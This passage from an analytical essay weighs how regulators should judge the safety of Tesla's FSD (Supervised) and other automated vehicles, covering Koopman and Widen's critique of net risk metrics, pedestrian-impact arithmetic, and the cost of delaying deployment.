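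New software has no crash record when a regulator must decide on it, and each update makes some of the existing record out of date. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, write that software failures can also come in clusters. A defective update or a power cut that disables traffic signals could affect hundreds of cars at once, so a good record from ordinary days may not predict the next bad day. Observing how the software behaves can reveal such weaknesses before anyone is hurt.

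Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. One of their objections concerns negligence, meaning less care than an ordinarily prudent person would take. They imagine automated vehicles that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They argue that the manufacturer shouldn't be able to excuse those deaths with the vehicles' overall safety record, just as a human driver who killed someone that way couldn't excuse it with years of safe driving.

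They also object to moving risk from one group to another. Suppose 100 people die in crashes, 20 of them pedestrians or cyclists. If a system cut the other 80 deaths by 60% but raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by 40%, the total would be:

80 × 0.4 + 20 × 1.4 = 32 + 28 = 60

Deaths would fall by 40%, but people who never chose to use the system would be in more danger. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk.

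Tesla's collision figures are poorly suited to detecting such a shift, because hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car. If a 1,900 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about:

50 × 75 ÷ (1,900 + 75) = 1.9 km/h

Hard braking during the 150 milliseconds that Tesla measures would add about 3.8 km/h to the car's change in speed, but the total would still be below the 8 km/h needed for a minor collision. Many collisions with pedestrians would therefore count as neither major nor minor unless a restraint deployed. Publishing the mileage and the number of pedestrians and cyclists hit by cars using the system would address the objection much better than any overall ratio. Until then, the crosswalk and cyclist tests are some of the most relevant evidence available.

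Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a feature such as automatic emergency braking makes a car safer and hides harm done by the automation. Their example mistakenly cites Goodall as finding that Autopilot raised crash rates by 11%, when that figure is his correction for drivers' ages. The general warning is still sound, though comparing cars within Tesla's own fleet largely avoids the problem.

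### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that developers should deploy automated cars once they are even modestly safer than human drivers, such as 10% safer. They reasoned that waiting for near-perfect cars would allow deaths that the available cars could have prevented. The argument applies to driver assistance if the supervised system is safer on average.

Switching off Tesla's FSD (Supervised) for a year could lead to roughly 50 additional deaths if the system halves deaths as it seems to halve major collisions. Tesla owners were on course to drive about 10 billion miles with it in 2026, and at the latest US rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, that much driving would involve about 102 deaths. The number of additional deaths could be lower, since people driving modern Teslas by hand may already have a lower death rate than average. It could be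 close to zero if the system's apparent advantage comes from when and where people use it.

This argument is strong against banning a system with a good record, but much weaker against requiring Tesla to fix a particular fault. The 2023 recall left Autopilot available, and the European speed cap arrived as a software update. Germany's ethics commission accepted the remaining risks of a system that improves on human driving only if those risks are technologically unavoidable. Running red lights is unlikely to meet that condition if an update can prevent it.

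Fixes can have costs of their own, however. Stricter attention warnings might annoy some owners into driving by hand. Suppose they moved 1 billion of the 10 billion miles to hand driving. After adjusting for road mix, hand-driven Teslas have 0.39 major collisions per million miles and cars using the system have 0.20, so the change would add about:

1,000 × (0.39 − 0.20) = 190 major collisions

The remaining 9 billion miles would produce about 1,800 major collisions at the old rate. The warnings would have to prevent about 11% of those to break even, assuming the whole gap between the two groups is real. A regulator could test whether they do by having Tesla introduce the stricter warnings in randomly chosen cars first.
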